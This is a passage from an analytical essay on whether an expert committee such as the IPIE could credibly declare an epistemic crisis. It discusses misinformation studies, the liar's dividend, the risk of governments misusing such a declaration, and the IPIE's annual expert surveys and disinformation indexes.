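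The best reply is that counting false stories misses much of the harm. Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied vaccine content on Facebook in early 2021. They estimated that unflagged posts casting doubt on vaccines did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination in the United States as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Many of the unflagged stories came from ordinary news outlets and were accurate but misleading. A small audience can also do serious damage if its members threaten election officials. And the studies from 2016 to 2021 are weak evidence about the effects of cheap, convincing AI video.

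The sceptics are right that the volume of misinformation is a poor basis for declaring a crisis, and the vaccine study supports them. Their evidence is much weaker on whether societies are losing their ways of settling disputes, because low exposure to fake news doesn't mean people on opposite sides would accept the same court ruling or recount.

### Who would believe the declaration?

Declaring an epistemic crisis works only if people believe the declarer, and the crisis destroys that belief. A famine, by contrast, is just as real when people doubt the classification, and donors can send food to people who have never heard of the IPC. If nearly everyone accepted the committee's evidence of an epistemic crisis, the country would have just settled a difficult factual dispute, which suggests that it isn't in a complete crisis. If half the country rejected the finding, the committee could achieve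 little even if it were right, and the rejection wouldn't prove it right, since people also reject wrong findings.

The declaration could even make the crisis worse. Dolezal and colleagues mention the "liar's dividend", the advantage that dishonest people gain when the public doubts everything. A minister recorded taking a bribe could dismiss the recording by citing the committee's announcement that nobody can tell real recordings from fake ones.

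A government would be a poor choice to make the announcement. In both 2024 and 2026, at least one of the two major American parties lacked a majority with even moderate trust in federal information. In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Critics called it a "Ministry of Truth", and the department suspended it after three weeks and closed it that August.

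Some of that suspicion is healthy, because a government could use a crisis to claim the power to remove posts, license news outlets or require people to prove their identity before publishing. In March 2020 Hungary made spreading falsehoods that hindered its pandemic response a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. In September 2026 the White House banned several news outlets. Fischer reports that CNN, MS NOW and Politico asked a judge to stop President Trump from reviving the ban. A government in such a dispute could cite a finding that the press had failed.

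An opposition party could also use a declaration to blame the government for the crisis, companies that sell AI detectors would find more customers, and researchers could expect more grants. To limit pressure on the committee, no payment or power should depend on its finding, just as none depends on a recession date. The committee should also start with narrow findings, such as "courts in this country can no longer authenticate audio recordings within a month". Lawyers on both sides could check that claim against their own cases, and it would be less useful to liars than a general announcement that truth had collapsed.

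### The International Panel on the Information Environment

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a non-profit legally based in Zürich, could try this. More than 200 experts had joined by its launch in May 2023, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Gina Neff and Ann Kristin Glenster join the International Panel* (2023). IPIE has a board of trustees, standing committees, and scientific panels that review research on particular topics. It is independent of governments, but it has taken a grant from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group founded by eBay's creator, and hostile politicians would certainly bring that up.

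Its best-known series is an annual survey of researchers. IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 438 respondents expected the information environment to worsen, up from 63 per cent in 2024 and 54 per cent in 2023. The Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026* (2026) reports a new high of three in four, among 470 experts in 71 countries. The 2026 respondents' biggest concern was unaccountable platforms, not generative AI.

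These figures measure expectations, and people who study disinformation may be gloomier than most. In 2025 only 17 per cent of those invited replied. If 60 per cent of the people invited expected things to get worse, and they were twice as likely to reply as the others, the survey would show 75 per cent. A constant bias can't explain the rise in pessimism since 2023, so that rise is probably real. But the researchers could all be right about the direction without knowing how bad things are, and a series in which most experts expect decline every year has no obvious onset date.

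The IPIE seems never to have set a threshold for a crisis. Its *Scientific Panel on Indexing the Information Environment* describes a panel set up to work out what a healthy information environment consists of and how to measure it. The IPIE also published *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments*, in which Esser, Solis, Chan and a dozen co-authors (2026) compare ten existing indexes. They found that most indexes rely on indirect evidence, such as people's perceptions or the structure of the media. They recommend using several indexes together and reading the scores as "comparative diagnostics", not as estimates of how much disinformation there is. That is sensible advice for comparing countries, but the scores are a weak basis for announcing that a country has too much disinformation, because they don't measure the amount.

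The IPIE could get closer to a dating body by asking the same experts every year about specific abilities, such as whether courts in their country can authenticate a recording, and by setting the thresholds before it sees the answers. It would also have to track which experts stop replying. In the 2025 survey, 34 per cent of the experts said they censored themselves on social media out of concern for their careers, and nearly a quarter had been harassed or had their private details published. The countries in the worst trouble may therefore produce the fewest answers, much as war zones produce the fewest hunger surveys. Publishing each country's response rate would at least show any sudden drop in replies.
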